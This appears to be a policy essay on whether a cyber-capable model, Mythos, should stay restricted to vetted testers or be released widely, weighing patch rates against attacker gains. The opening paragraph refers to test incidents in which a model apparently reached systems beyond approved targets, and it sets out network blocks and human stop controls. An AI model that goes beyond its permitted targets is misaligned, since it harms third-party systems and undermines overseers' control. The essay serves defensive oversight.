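The right controls are technical and apply to every customer. A tester should block connections to everything except approved targets, check that the blocks work before starting, and have someone watching who can stop the model. The developer can require this in its contract and monitor for contact with addresses outside the agreed list. Better training can also make a model more likely to stop when it reaches what looks like a real system, but a tester shouldn't rely on that alone.

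Like the risk of a leak, this risk grows as access widens. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told SC Media that adding partners meant more access-control problems and "a larger blast radius if controls fail". He was talking about the June expansion in general, but the test incidents are a good example. Doubling the number of vetted testers roughly doubles the number of environments that someone could misconfigure.

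### The case for earlier general release

The best argument for releasing a model like Mythos sooner is that most of the people who need to fix software are outside the preview. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations by June, but it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the total were only 200,000, the preview would reach about 0.1% of them. Its members were much more important than average because so many other companies run their software, but they can't repair a hospital's own scheduling system or a small utility's website.

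Wider access might also shorten h. Companies fix their own code much faster than volunteers fix open-source projects, as the Claude Security figures show. Every company that can scan, repair and test its own software adds people to do the work. In a small preview, findings pile up at the few organisations with access and the few firms that review the findings.

If attackers can already buy GPT-5.5 or download a model a few months behind the restricted one, they lose less from the restriction than defenders do. Schneier disputes that the model is as good as Anthropic says, and wider access would also let independent researchers settle the question.

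A general release with safeguards only partly answers this argument, because the safeguards on Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Products that run Mythos 5 don't fully answer it either, because their users get only the outputs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Sherlock's description of everyone else as "still outside the club" remains fair for many researchers.

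### The case for longer restriction

The best argument for waiting is that repairs are slow. If repairing half of the known flaws takes 230 days (h = 230), 91% are still open when the model is released to everyone after 30 days, compared with 53% after 210 days. Slower repairs make an early release more useful to attackers, because more flaws remain open for anyone with a capable model to find again.

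Restricting a model for too long is easier to correct than releasing it too early, because a developer can open a restricted model next week but can't undo attacks made with a released one. A company that considers its safeguards too weak, as Anthropic did in May, has a good reason to keep waiting even when a rival doesn't.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 doesn't fully defeat this argument. GPT-5.5, a public model, did as well as Mythos Preview on one simulated attack, but Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in writing exploits. Attackers who can already find flaws may be held back mainly by the difficulty of turning them into reliable attacks, so it could be worth continuing to restrict that skill after the ability to find flaws has become common. Anthropic and OpenAI now do something similar by selling their best models to everyone but reserving exploit development for vetted teams.

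But the argument assumes that defenders use the extra time, and open-source maintainers have been slow to patch flaws. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of patched flaws rose from 97 to 629, or about three a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the other 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported, if all of them are real and need a patch. In the autumn, Anthropic's models were adding about 215 candidate flaws a day. At those rates, another month of restricted access would bring roughly 100 more patches and 6,400 more candidates. Paying people to check and repair flaws would therefore probably protect open-source users more than extending the restriction.
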